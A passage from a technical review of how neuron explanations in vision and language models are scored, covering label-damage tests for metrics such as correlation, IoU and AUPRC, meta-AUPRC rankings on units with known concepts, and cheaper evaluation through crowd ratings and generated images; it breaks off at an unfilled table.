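Spearman correlation may deserve a somewhat better result than the published one. For yes-or-no data it equals Pearson correlation, provided that tied values share their average rank, so it should pass the simulated tests just as Pearson does. But in the published simulation at a frequency of 1%, removing half the labels lowers Spearman by 0.008, compared with 0.147 for Pearson. The code must have ranked tied inputs in an arbitrary order, which adds noise and hides most of the fall.

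Real units have fewer tied activations, but yes-or-no labels still produce many ties. With average ranks, the formula in the previous section implies that Spearman correlation would fall by about 0.008 on the rescaled range for an ImageNet class that the unit ranks perfectly, which would be enough to pass the test. Pearson is still preferable because its fall doesn't shrink as concepts get rarer, while Spearman's does.

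#### Combining scores

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, each of which fails the test that the other passes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng combined other pairs of metrics in the same way. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed both simulated tests, and it fell for at least 90% of units in the two ImageNet settings. Combining recall with AUC didn't help, because neither is sensitive to extra labels. Nor did combining precision with inverse balanced accuracy, because neither is sensitive to missing labels when the concept is rare.

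### Real categories and other amounts

No one would propose a random half of the dog images as a concept label. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced the correct concept with its largest subclass for the vision transformer's broader-category units, and with its smallest superclass for the single-class units.

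| Score | Random half | Largest subclass | Random doubling | Smallest superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 96.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | 51.6% | 54.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| AUC | 99.2% | 97.1% | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |

The paper calls the results essentially identical, and the same scores do pass, but balanced accuracy goes from 0% to 64.5%. A likely reason is that a real superclass often contains far more than twice as many images as the class, which makes the error easier to detect.

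Varying the amount of change supports this reading. In another run on the transformer's output units, balanced accuracy fell for 9% of units when the experimenters increased the labels by a third, 24% when they doubled them and 64% when they tripled them. Accuracy fell for 16%, 63% and 99.9% of units, so it would have passed the extra labels test if the standard change had been a tripling. The five recommended scores fell for more than 92% of units at every amount, and also when the experimenters varied the required fall from 0.0001 to 0.01. The finding about which scores pass is therefore fairly robust, but the exact percentages for the failing scores mean little.

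### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng present the tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both comfortably, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change which label scores highest. The final recommendation on the poster for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists only correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU.

Some scores also have a weakness with labels unrelated to the unit. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a score should have and proves which scores have them. One is a *constant baseline*, meaning that random labels get the same expected score whatever their size. Correlation has this property, but F1 and IoU don't, which causes the problem with the colour labels at loose cutoffs. Neither label test would reveal this weakness because both start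 from a correct concept. The paper also proposes the plain average of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy, which has a constant baseline. By the formulas above, this average would fall by at least 1/8 in both tests for an ideal unit, so it looks like a good candidate here too.

Each test also only adds labels or only removes them. If a unit responds to horses and is labeled "grass", the label both includes lawns without horses and leaves out horses on sand. A score that passes both tests will usually penalize such a label, but the tests don't measure how much weight the score gives each error.

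Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say their results agree with the conventional view that AUC works poorly on unbalanced data, such as labels for rare concepts, and AUPRC works well. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that view in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that AUPRC is not generally better for comparing models on unbalanced data, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. Their result doesn't affect the arithmetic for ideal units, whose AUC barely changes when the labels are doubled, so the case against AUC should rest on that arithmetic rather than on a general rule about imbalance.

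#### The hidden units' concepts

In the two hidden-layer settings, the "correct" concept was the one with the highest IoU at a cutoff of 0.5%. This favours IoU. A unit active on 0.5% of images can't have a high IoU with a much larger concept, so the selection removes the pairs for which, as the next calculation shows, IoU hardly responds to missing labels. IoU reached 100% and 99.8% in these settings.

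Without them, its average on missing labels would be 91.5%, still a pass. If one also leaves out the two bird settings, where every concept covers at least 5% of the images, the average drops to 87.3%. Correlation doesn't depend on the choice of settings in this way:

| Setting | Correlation | IoU | AUPRC | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, output units | 99.9% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 21.4% |
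| ImageNet, hidden units | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 46.6% |
| Places365, output units | 99.1% | 56.8% | 84.4% | 41.5% |
| Places365, hidden units | 100% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 50.3% |
| CUB200, bottleneck units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CUB200, linear probes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2-small, output units | 97.5% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, output units | 98.7% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 28.6% |

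The project page for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives a stricter pass mark than the paper, requiring the score to fall at least 90% of the time in each setting. By that standard, IoU, F1 and AUPRC fail the missing labels test on the Places365 output units, and only correlation and cosine pass.

#### When the unit is on far less often than the concept

The Places365 result is odd at first sight, because the formula for IoU guarantees a fall, on average, when labels go missing. But the fall can be very small. Suppose a unit is on for a share α of the inputs, all of them inside a concept of frequency *p*. Its IoU is α/*p*. Deleting half the labels halves the overlap, but it also removes nearly half of the union, so

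$$\mathrm{IoU}^- = \frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha + p/2 - \alpha/2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + p}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}^+ = \frac{\alpha}{2p}$$

With α = 0.005 and *p* = 0.05, the IoU is 0.100 for the correct labels. Removing half of them lowers it by about a tenth, to 0.091, and adding an equal number of false labels halves it, to 0.050. If the concept is more than about 30 times as common as the unit's activity, removing half of the labels lowers the IoU by less than 0.001 on average.

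This probably explains the Places365 result, though the link is inferred from the published percentages. Recall also suggests how tight the cutoff was. It fails to fall only if every active image of the class keeps its label, which has a probability of 1/2^*m* for *m* such images. This happened for 4.3% of units in the Places365 output layer, about what one would expect with four or five such images (6.3% and 3.1%).

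Suppose a unit is active on only five images, all from a class of 100, the number per class in the Places365 validation set. Its IoU is 0.05. Removing half the labels usually leaves two or three of the five active images labelled. The IoU falls to about 0.038 if two remain and rises to about 0.057 if three do. IoU would therefore fall for roughly half the units, which is close to the reported 56.8%. AUPRC, which is close to recall times precision here, would rise only if four or five labels remained, so it would fall for 81% of units, compared with the reported 84.4%.

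The calculation assumes that the three scores shared a cutoff in this setting, but they may not have, because the experimenters tuned the cutoff separately for each score. The experimenters also deleted labels only once per unit. If they had averaged over many deletions, IoU would fall by about 0.002 in this example, just enough to pass the test.

At a tight cutoff, IoU gives little protection against labels that are too narrow. A real subclass can score higher than a random half of the concept's labels. If the unit's strongest activations are all on poodles, the IoU for "poodle" will be far higher than for "dog", even if the unit responds to every breed. Precision and recall don't solve this, because they use the same cutoff. Correlation over the full range of activations includes the weaker responses to other dogs.

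### Use of the tests since 2025

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation in a study with human raters because it passes these tests. Raters see more of the images that matter most to the score, much as in top-and-random sampling, but each over-represented image gets proportionally less weight, which removes the sampling bias.

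Zaigrajew and colleagues note that neither score in the CoSy benchmark, inverse AUC or mean activation difference, passes both tests. They therefore added correlation, which ranks the methods differently, as described in the previous section. Their own method ranks first on all three scores when the scores are averaged over all their networks.

Other papers still use the kinds of scores that fail these tests. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports an inverse AUC and a correlation score on generated images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) relies on a mean activation rate for units in the second-to-last layer. This may be partly habit, but these scores also suit generated images, which lack complete concept labels.

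Later evidence against top-and-random sampling comes from language models. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons from a benchmark in which GPT-4 reads an explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The benchmark lists the neuron's strongest text passages before the random ones. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five passages reaches a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so the comparison somewhat overstates its performance. Still, a score that a rule can beat while ignoring the label is weak evidence for the label. The same check is easy to run on images by testing whether the real label scores higher than the best guess based only on how the sample was drawn.

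## Testing a score on units whose concept is known

The label tests compare a correct concept with damaged copies of it, but someone labelling a unit has to choose from hundreds of real concepts, some of them closely related. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore adds a test on units whose correct label is known by design, such as the class outputs of a classifier or the attribute units of a concept bottleneck model. The test measures whether a score ranks the correct labels above the wrong ones.

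### Ranking all the pairs

The experimenters take a set of units *K* and a list of candidate concepts *C* that includes the right one for each unit. They compute the score for every pairing of a unit with a concept. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes this gives about a million pairs, of which one in a thousand is right. They then sort all the pairs by score and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the right ones. They call the result *meta-AUPRC*, because AUPRC is also one of the scores under test. If no pairs tie, it is

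$$\text{meta-AUPRC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j=1}^{|K|}\frac{j}{n_j}$$

where *n*ⱼ is the position of the *j*-th right pair in the sorted list. It is 1 if every right pair comes before every wrong one, and about 1/|*C*| for a random order.

Pooling the units makes the test stricter than checking whether each unit gets its correct label. Suppose one unit scores 0.9 with its correct label and 0.3 with a wrong one, and another unit scores 0.25 and 0.1. Each unit scores higher with its correct label, but the pooled order is correct, wrong, correct, wrong, so the meta-AUPRC is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A high value therefore requires scores that are comparable between units. This comparability matters when all units share an acceptance threshold, but not when choosing the best label for a single unit.

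### Results in ten settings

The ten settings use five models and four datasets. The concept labels come from people in some settings and from the image-text model SigLIP in others. The broader-category settings add 400 WordNet categories, both as units and as candidate labels.

| Units and labels | Correlation | Cosine | AUPRC | F1/IoU | AUC | Recall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
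| ImageNet classes, human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet classes, SigLIP | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.021 |
| Broader categories added, human | 0.940 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.714 | 0.083 | 0.013 |
| Broader categories added, SigLIP | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.576 | 0.005 |
| Places365 classes, human | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.964 | 0.021 |
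| Places365 classes, SigLIP | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.762 | 0.121 |
| CUB200, bottleneck units | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.671 | 0.639 | 0.705 | 0.396 | 0.423 |
| CUB200, linear probes | 0.468 | 0.407 | 0.298 | 0.279 | 0.203 | 0.108 | 0.219 |
| GPT-2-small, tokens | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.975 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2-XL, tokens | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.919 | 0.995 | 0.014 |
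| **Average** | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.765 | 0.672 | 0.085 |

Correlation has the highest average and never ranks below third. The five scores that pass both label tests also have the five highest averages here, but the lowest of them, IoU, is only slightly ahead of inverse balanced accuracy (0.809) and precision (0.804), which both fail the missing labels test.

The ranking of the metrics depends on the source of the labels. AUPRC comes first in all three ImageNet and Places365 settings with SigLIP labels, probably because it uses only the order of SigLIP's probabilities. It therefore doesn't matter if SigLIP gives every image of a class a probability of only 0.2. IoU rounds that probability to zero, so it counts none of those images as belonging to the class.

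#### Where the binary scores can't differ

In the two settings with plain classes and human labels, most of the binary scores are identical. On ImageNet, recall, precision, IoU, accuracy and both kinds of balanced accuracy all get 0.9989. They match because every class has the same number of images and a shared cutoff turns every unit on for the same number of images. Only the overlap can vary freely between pairs, and all six scores rise with it, so they rank the pairs in the same order. These settings therefore give no reason to prefer one of these six scores over another. In the other eight settings, IoU beats precision in five and loses in three.

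### How the candidate list decides the result

The plain ImageNet classes are also an easy test because no candidate contains another. If a unit responds to poodles, every wrong label is a class with few or no poodles. Adding the broader categories introduces labels such as "dog" and "animal", which cover everything the poodle unit responds to, and recall's result on the test drops from 0.999 to 0.083.

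Broader labels can explain the size of the drop. Each has at least as high a recall as "poodle", so the right label can at best tie with them. If a typical unit had eleven such labels, about one in twelve (0.083) of the top-scoring pairs would be right.

Mean activation difference falls almost as far, from 0.999 to 0.187, probably because of labels that are too narrow. A "dog" unit responds about as strongly to poodles as to dogs in general, so each breed gets nearly the same score as "dog". In the pooled list, the pairs that match the unit to a breed can easily outrank the correct pairs of less responsive units.

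Precision also favours narrow labels, yet it still reaches 0.859, possibly because of the cutoff. A cutoff that suits the class units would be near 0.1%, or 50 images. At that level, the 50 images that activate a "dog" unit are spread over more than a hundred breeds and cover little of any one breed. A looser cutoff would give narrow labels much higher precision, so 0.859 is not good evidence that precision avoids this error.

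With SigLIP labels, recall falls only from 0.864 to 0.576. SigLIP may not give every poodle photograph a high probability of showing an "animal", and the broad label would then lose points for a reason unrelated to its breadth.

*CoSy* uses an even easier candidate list. It checks its scores on 50 output units from each of four classifiers, using generated images to compare the right class with randomly chosen classes. The right classes have an average inverse AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and the random ones 0.44 to 0.49. This confirms that the scores depend on the label, but random classes are rarely similar to the right one, so the check can't reveal a bias towards broad or narrow labels.

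Changing the probe images and the vocabulary together also makes the task harder. Oikarinen and Weng tested labelling methods on 267 Places365 output units whose class name appears in Broden. With Broden's images and concepts, Network Dissection labelled 44% of them correctly and CLIP-Dissect 58%. These percentages aren't comparable with meta-AUPRC, but IoU's 0.964 on Places365 does depend on using a list of 365 scenes and images chosen to show them.

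### Graded activations and the tuned cutoff

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest that graded scores tend to do better than binary ones because reducing activations to on or off discards information, and because a single cutoff rarely suits every unit.

The results across settings support the second reason. Where all classes are the same size, one cutoff fits every unit and IoU almost matches correlation (0.964 against 0.969 on Places365). On the bird attributes, which appear in anywhere from 5% of the images to far more, IoU falls to 0.639 while correlation falls only to 0.888. For example, if the cutoff keeps the 10% of images that activate a unit most, a perfect unit for an attribute found in 40% of the images can't have an IoU above 0.25, and a wrong pairing with a concept found in closer to 10% of the images can score higher.

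Some metrics that use graded activations still do worse than IoU, though. Inverse AUC averages 0.757 and mean activation difference 0.695. Spearman correlation is last by a wide margin, but its score of 0.002 on plain ImageNet classes is suspicious. When all concepts have the same frequency and the activations have few ties, Spearman with average ranks for ties should order the pairs exactly as inverse AUC does, and inverse AUC gets 0.942. The code's handling of tied labels probably explains most of that gap, but it can't be the full explanation, because Spearman also gets only 0.021 with SigLIP's graded labels, which should have few ties.

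Binary scores look better in the published results than they would in real use. In each setting, the experimenters tuned the cutoff α for each binary score on a random 5% of the units, which is only five or six of the 112 bird attributes, and tested on the rest. Someone labelling hidden units has no correct labels to tune on and would have to use a cutoff tuned on other units. Correlation has no cutoff, so its advantage on hidden units could be larger than the averages suggest.

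### Adding a constant breaks cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ranks second on average, but adding a constant to the units' activations can make it fail. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added 1 to every activation of the bird bottleneck units and repeated the test. In their table, its result drops from 0.899 to 0.044, while the results for all other scores stay the same.

For yes-or-no labels, the reason is visible if cosine is written in terms of the correlation *r*, the concept frequency *p*, and the unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

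$$\cos = \frac{r\,\sigma\sqrt{1-p} + \mu\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity is proportional to the covariance between the unit's activations and the concept labels, plus the product of their means. Only the covariance depends on whether the unit and concept match. The product of the means grows with the unit's average activation and favours common concepts. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when an attribute is present and 0 otherwise has a cosine of 1 with the right label. If that attribute appears in 5% of the images, the unit's cosine with an unrelated attribute found in half the images is 0.16. Adding 1 to all the unit's activations changes these scores to 0.42 and 0.69, so the unrelated attribute scores higher than the right one.

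In the text beside the table, the drop is from 99.07% to 0.93%. These figures equal 106/107 and 1/107. Setting aside five of the 112 units for tuning would leave 107, so the figures may be the share of units whose correct label scored highest.

The shift matters because a unit's average level has no functional importance. Changing the next layer's bias, the constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs, can cancel it. Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the means. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses a variant called *cos cubed*, which subtracts the means and cubes the values to emphasise strong activations before taking the cosine. On the output units of a ResNet-50, cos cubed did much better than plain cosine and nearly as well as SoftWPMI.

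### Do the results carry over to hidden units?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng are confident that their label tests generalise, but they advise against relying too strongly on the ranking of scores on known units, because output units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

One difference between output units and hidden units is how well any label fits. In *CoSy*, the correct class for output units of a ViT-B/16 has an average inverse AUC of 0.99 and a normalised mean activation difference of 13.1. In the last hidden layer, the best of three labelling methods reaches only 0.89 and 1.7. The hidden units' labels may be wrong, or the units may have no good label, and without knowing the right answer, nobody can tell which. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* allows for the second possibility and criticises earlier methods for assuming that every unit has a well-defined function.

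Hidden units can also respond to several unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one unit that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, and another that responds to people in some images and brackets in others. The known-concept test gives each unit exactly one correct label, so it doesn't cover these cases.

Suppose a unit is on for every donut and every carrot and for nothing else, and that each appears in 1% of the images. "Donut" and "carrot" each have a correlation of 0.70 with the unit and an IoU of 0.5. "Food", if it covers 10% of the images, has a correlation of 0.43 and an IoU of 0.2. Correlation and IoU would therefore rank "donut" and "carrot" above "food", although each describes only half of what the unit responds to. Recall would rank "food" highest because it covers everything the unit responds to, but "food" also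 wrongly implies that the unit responds to bread and soup. The test can't determine which label is better. Allowing "donut OR carrot" as a candidate would solve the problem, because that label gets a perfect score on all three metrics.

A unit trained on a concept may respond to something else, so its known label may be wrong. The bottleneck units predict the bird attributes with 96.8% accuracy and the linear probes with 89.8%. Correlation's meta-AUPRC is 0.888 on the bottleneck units and 0.468 on the probes, and every other score in the table is also lower on the probes. Some of the probes may have learned something other than their target, in which case a low score for the known label is correct. The source of the labels could also contribute to the drop. The paper's list of settings gives human labels for the probes, but the heading of its results table gives SigLIP.

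Oikarinen (2026) notes in *Beyond Top Activations* that ImageNet's human labels also contain errors and ambiguities. A validation experiment there used classes that seemed less ambiguous, but some ambiguity remained.

### Building units with a known answer

Artificial units avoid doubt about what a unit has learned. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Most work on numbers or strings, but 140 imitate a unit that responds to one concept, such as "plants and botany", and 60 imitate a unit that responds to either of two. A language model simulates each of these units by returning the probability that a word is associated with the unit's concept. This probability averaged 0.85 for words people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts.

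Schwettmann and colleagues used the functions to test methods that write descriptions, and even the best method failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. They did not compare scores, but the 60 two-concept functions would suit such a comparison well because output units don't provide a two-concept case. The functions take only text as input. For images, a segmentation model that outlines a chosen concept could serve as the unit.

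Generating the activations is simpler still. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* simulates a concept that is present in 0.2% of the inputs. It draws activations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 where the concept is present, and with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 elsewhere. The paper uses this design to measure how quickly each score settles as the sample grows, not which score finds the right label.

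With these settings, the planted concept has an inverse AUC of 0.97 but a correlation of only 0.09. Only about one in 70 of the strongest 0.2% of activations has the concept, because the curve for inputs without it is wider and there are 499 times as many of those inputs. The IoU at that cutoff is 0.007. A person looking at the top images would reject the planted label, even though it is the only concept that affects the unit. A fair ranking test of the scores would therefore have to vary the width of both curves and the concept frequency, ideally over values measured in real hidden layers.

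## Scoring when concept labels are costly or incomplete

Correlation, IoU and the other scores that pass the label tests require a concept label for every image in the probe dataset. ImageNet and Broden provide these for the concepts in their own vocabularies. But some newer labelling methods produce free-text descriptions, such as "vibrant green elements in nature", which no dataset has labels for. To check such a description, someone can pay people to look at images, generate images from the description, or use a model to identify which images fit it. The choice limits which scores they can compute.

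### Raters who see only the top images

In the cheapest kind of study, people see the images that activate a unit most and pick those that fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.06 on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk for one person to judge 15 images. Like the 2017 check of Network Dissection's labels, such a study measures only recall, so labels that are too broad score well.

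Adding random images introduces a bias of its own. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 100 show dogs and 900 show other animals, and a unit is on for every dog image and no others. Raters see 22 images where the unit is on and 22 random ones where it is off. On average, two of the random images show an animal.

| Images used | Correlation for "dog" | Correlation for "animal" |
|---|---|---|
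| All 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 22 top and 22 random, equal weight | 1 | 0.91 |
| The same 44, reweighted | 1 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, "animal" looks almost as good as "dog", because the unit is on for 22 of the 24 animals in the sample but only 100 of the 1,000 in the dataset. The correction weights each image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under uniform sampling and *q* its probability under the sampling used. Every image has a *p* of 1/10,000. Half the draws go to the 100 dogs, so each dog has a *q* of 0.5/100 and a weight of 0.02. Each other image has a *q* of 0.5/9,900 and a weight of 1.98. The weighted sample then has the same proportions as the dataset: 1% dogs, 9% other animals and 90% neither.

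Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Suppose the label is "canine" and the dataset has 100 wolves and foxes as well as the 100 dogs. The true correlation is then 0.70. About 80% of samples contain no wolf or fox among the 22 random images, and in those the correlation is 1 with or without weights. If a sample contains exactly one, the reweighted correlation is 0.42. A useful estimate needs a larger sample or a better way of choosing it.

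The bias also appears in practice. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) re-examined language model neuron explanations with very high correlations on top-and-random samples and found that the explanations had fairly low F1 scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* attributes the gap to top-and-random sampling.

### Estimating correlation from a few hundred ratings

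Paying people to label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one unit and one label would cost about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and three colleagues estimate the correlation between the unit and the label for about $2 by choosing the images more carefully and allowing for raters' mistakes.

#### Choosing the images

The best images to rate are those that contribute most to the correlation. Let *ā* and *c̄* be an image's activation and concept label after subtracting their means. The sampling distribution with the least variance is

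$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

For a concept found in 2% of images, this makes an image with the concept 49 times as likely to appear in the sample as an image without it that has the same activation. The true labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP, the image-text model, supplies estimates. The researchers then mix in some uniform sampling:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

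The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, even one that SigLIP wrongly rules out. It also keeps *q* at or above a fifth of *p*, so no rating can have a weight above 5.

This method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per unit, the average error in the correlation was 9% for the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, compared with 68% under uniform sampling. For 217 units whose concepts SigLIP barely recognised, both methods had an error of 27%. Sampling by activation alone also did much better than uniform sampling, but not as well as sampling guided by SigLIP.

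#### Combining noisy ratings

Raters on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. For rare concepts, this error rate would produce far more false positives than true positives. Suppose one person judged whether each of 50,000 images belonged to an ImageNet class with 50 images, with a 23% chance of error on each. They would correctly assign about 38 images to the class and wrongly assign about 11,500. A unit that was on for exactly the 50 images in the class would have a correlation of 0.04 with these labels instead of 1. Taking the majority vote of three such raters would raise the correlation only to 0.07.

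The study instead uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability that the concept is present. If raters err independently at the same rate, this is

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\text{prior}}{1-\text{prior}}\left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^{\text{yes votes} - \text{no votes}}$$

With a prior of 0.05 for every image, three yes votes out of three give a 0.66 probability that the concept is present, and two out of three give only 0.15. A majority vote would count both results as a definite yes. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives a prior of 0.5 for an image, two yes votes out of three give 0.77.

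Oikarinen and colleagues tested the whole procedure on ten ResNet-50 units, with 600 images per unit and nine raters per image, using ImageNet's labels as ground truth. Careful sampling and Bayesian aggregation together reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 40-fold. For the main study, they paid three raters to judge each of 180 images for each pair of unit and label, at $2.16 per pair, or $2,160 for 1,000 pairs. They estimate that the study would have cost about $90,000 without these two methods. At $2.16 per pair, they expect an error in the correlation of around 20% when the prior comes from SigLIP and 25% when it is constant.

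The ratings are still inconsistent. Agreement between raters in the main study, measured by *Fleiss's kappa* (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for a vision transformer. On the test units, agreement was 0.77 among three of the researchers and 0.40 among the paid raters. Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. For example, one method sometimes produces the label "undetermined selectivity", and nobody can sensibly decide which images show that.

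#### Which labelling methods did best

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 random units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet. Two of the methods, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, use language models. MAIA is an agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. Linear explanations are normally weighted sums of concepts, but here they were limited to a single concept. The table gives the mean correlation for concept labels from SigLIP alone, from raters with SigLIP's prior, and from raters with the constant prior. The SigLIP-only scores cover all units in the layer for every method except MAIA.

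| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters + SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters + SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
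| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear explanations rank first in every column, as they did in the 2025 version of the study, which had a third of the budget. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because linear explanations are the only one of the five methods fitted to the whole range of activations. They suggest that the language-model methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce overly specific labels, and that the quality of these labels also varies more from unit to unit.

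The size of the lead is less certain because SigLIP was used to choose the labels for the linear explanations, to help select the five methods and the images, and to supply the prior. With the constant prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). On ResNet-50, with the same prior, it is 0.024 (*p* = 0.06). The lead over the other three methods remains statistically significant on both networks. MAIA also falls from third place to last on the vision transformer, so the order of the methods is less stable than the first two columns for each network suggest.

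Another test used the labels to find ResNet-50 units that could classify categories from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, units found through linear explanations had a mean AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect. On Places365, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.727 and 0.726. Together, these results support a modest advantage for linear explanations over CLIP-Dissect.

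### Images generated from the label

*CoSy* works without raters by generating 50 images of the label with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. It compares the network's responses to these images with those to a control set of natural photographs, usually the validation set of the network's training dataset. After averaging each activation map, *CoSy* computes the inverse AUC, counting ties as zero, and the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

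The method depends on the generated pictures resembling real ones. Kopf and colleagues, who developed it, used CLIP to measure the similarity between generated and natural images of the same class. The prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the class name, gave an average similarity of 0.72 on ImageNet, while a prompt for a painting gave 0.64. For scenes, "photo of" worked better than a prompt for a close-up. Output units responded slightly more to generated images than to natural ones of the same class, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The choice of random seed also mattered little, with a mean inverse AUC of 0.998 over ten seeds for each of six classes.

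They then compared labelling methods on hidden units in six networks. INVERT had the highest or joint highest inverse AUC in five of them, and CLIP-Dissect had the highest mean activation difference in five. INVERT chooses its labels by inverse AUC, so its lead on that score is expected. MILAN, which writes free-text descriptions, had inverse AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. But some of its labels are phrases like "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to depict, so a low score doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The same problem could contribute to all the methods' lower scores in early layers, where units respond to simple patterns.

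#### Unlabelled positives in the control set

Only the generated images count as positives, although the control photographs can show the concept too. The ImageNet validation set has 118 dog breeds with 50 images each, or 5,900 dogs. Suppose a unit labeled "dog" is on for every dog and nothing else. The table compares its scores when only the 50 generated dogs count as positives with its scores when the 5,900 photographed dogs count too.

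| Score | Only generated dogs labelled | All dogs labelled |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.008 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.09 | 1 |
| Inverse AUC (ties count half) | 0.94 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |

IoU and correlation are useless here because they count 5,900 correct responses as errors. Inverse AUC is barely affected, since the unlabelled dogs make up only 12% of the controls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore calls insensitivity to missing labels desirable for this kind of data, but warns against relying only on scores with this property.

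Because of the same insensitivity, labels that are too narrow can also score well. For this unit, "pug" also has an inverse AUC of 0.94, because generated pugs activate the unit as much as other dogs do. If the unit's activations are graded and pugs activate it more strongly than 90% of the control dogs do, "pug" scores 0.99, higher than "dog", even though the unit responds to every breed.

As a check, *CoSy* removes the target class from the controls, and the true labels' average inverse AUCs stay the same to two decimal places. This is reassuring only for narrow concepts, because a single class makes up 0.1% of the controls. Unlabelled positives have a larger effect when the concept is broader.

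Unlabelled positives affect the mean activation difference even more, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation of the controls. A binary unit that matches its concept perfectly scores 32 for a single ImageNet class but 2.7 for "dog". Comparing these scores between units can therefore favour the unit with the narrower concept, even if both labels are exactly right.

Another problem with broad labels is that 50 pictures may not cover what the word means. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and the broader WordNet terms above them, up to "entity". They found no relation between how broad a term was and how similar its images were to one another. If most of the generated "animals" are dogs, a dog unit will score well for "animal". Kopf and colleagues leave open how broad a label should be.

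### Combining recall and precision from different sources

Top-image ratings measure recall and generated images measure precision, so each can make up for what the other misses. In a similar approach for language models, Huang and colleagues measured precision on text generated from the explanation and recall on existing text labelled by a model, then combined the two into an F1 score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests a version that estimates recall from human ratings.

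For the on-off dog unit, suppose raters see a random selection of the images where it is on, and one in five generated "animals" is a dog. The expected scores are:

| Label | Recall, from raters | Precision, from generated images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
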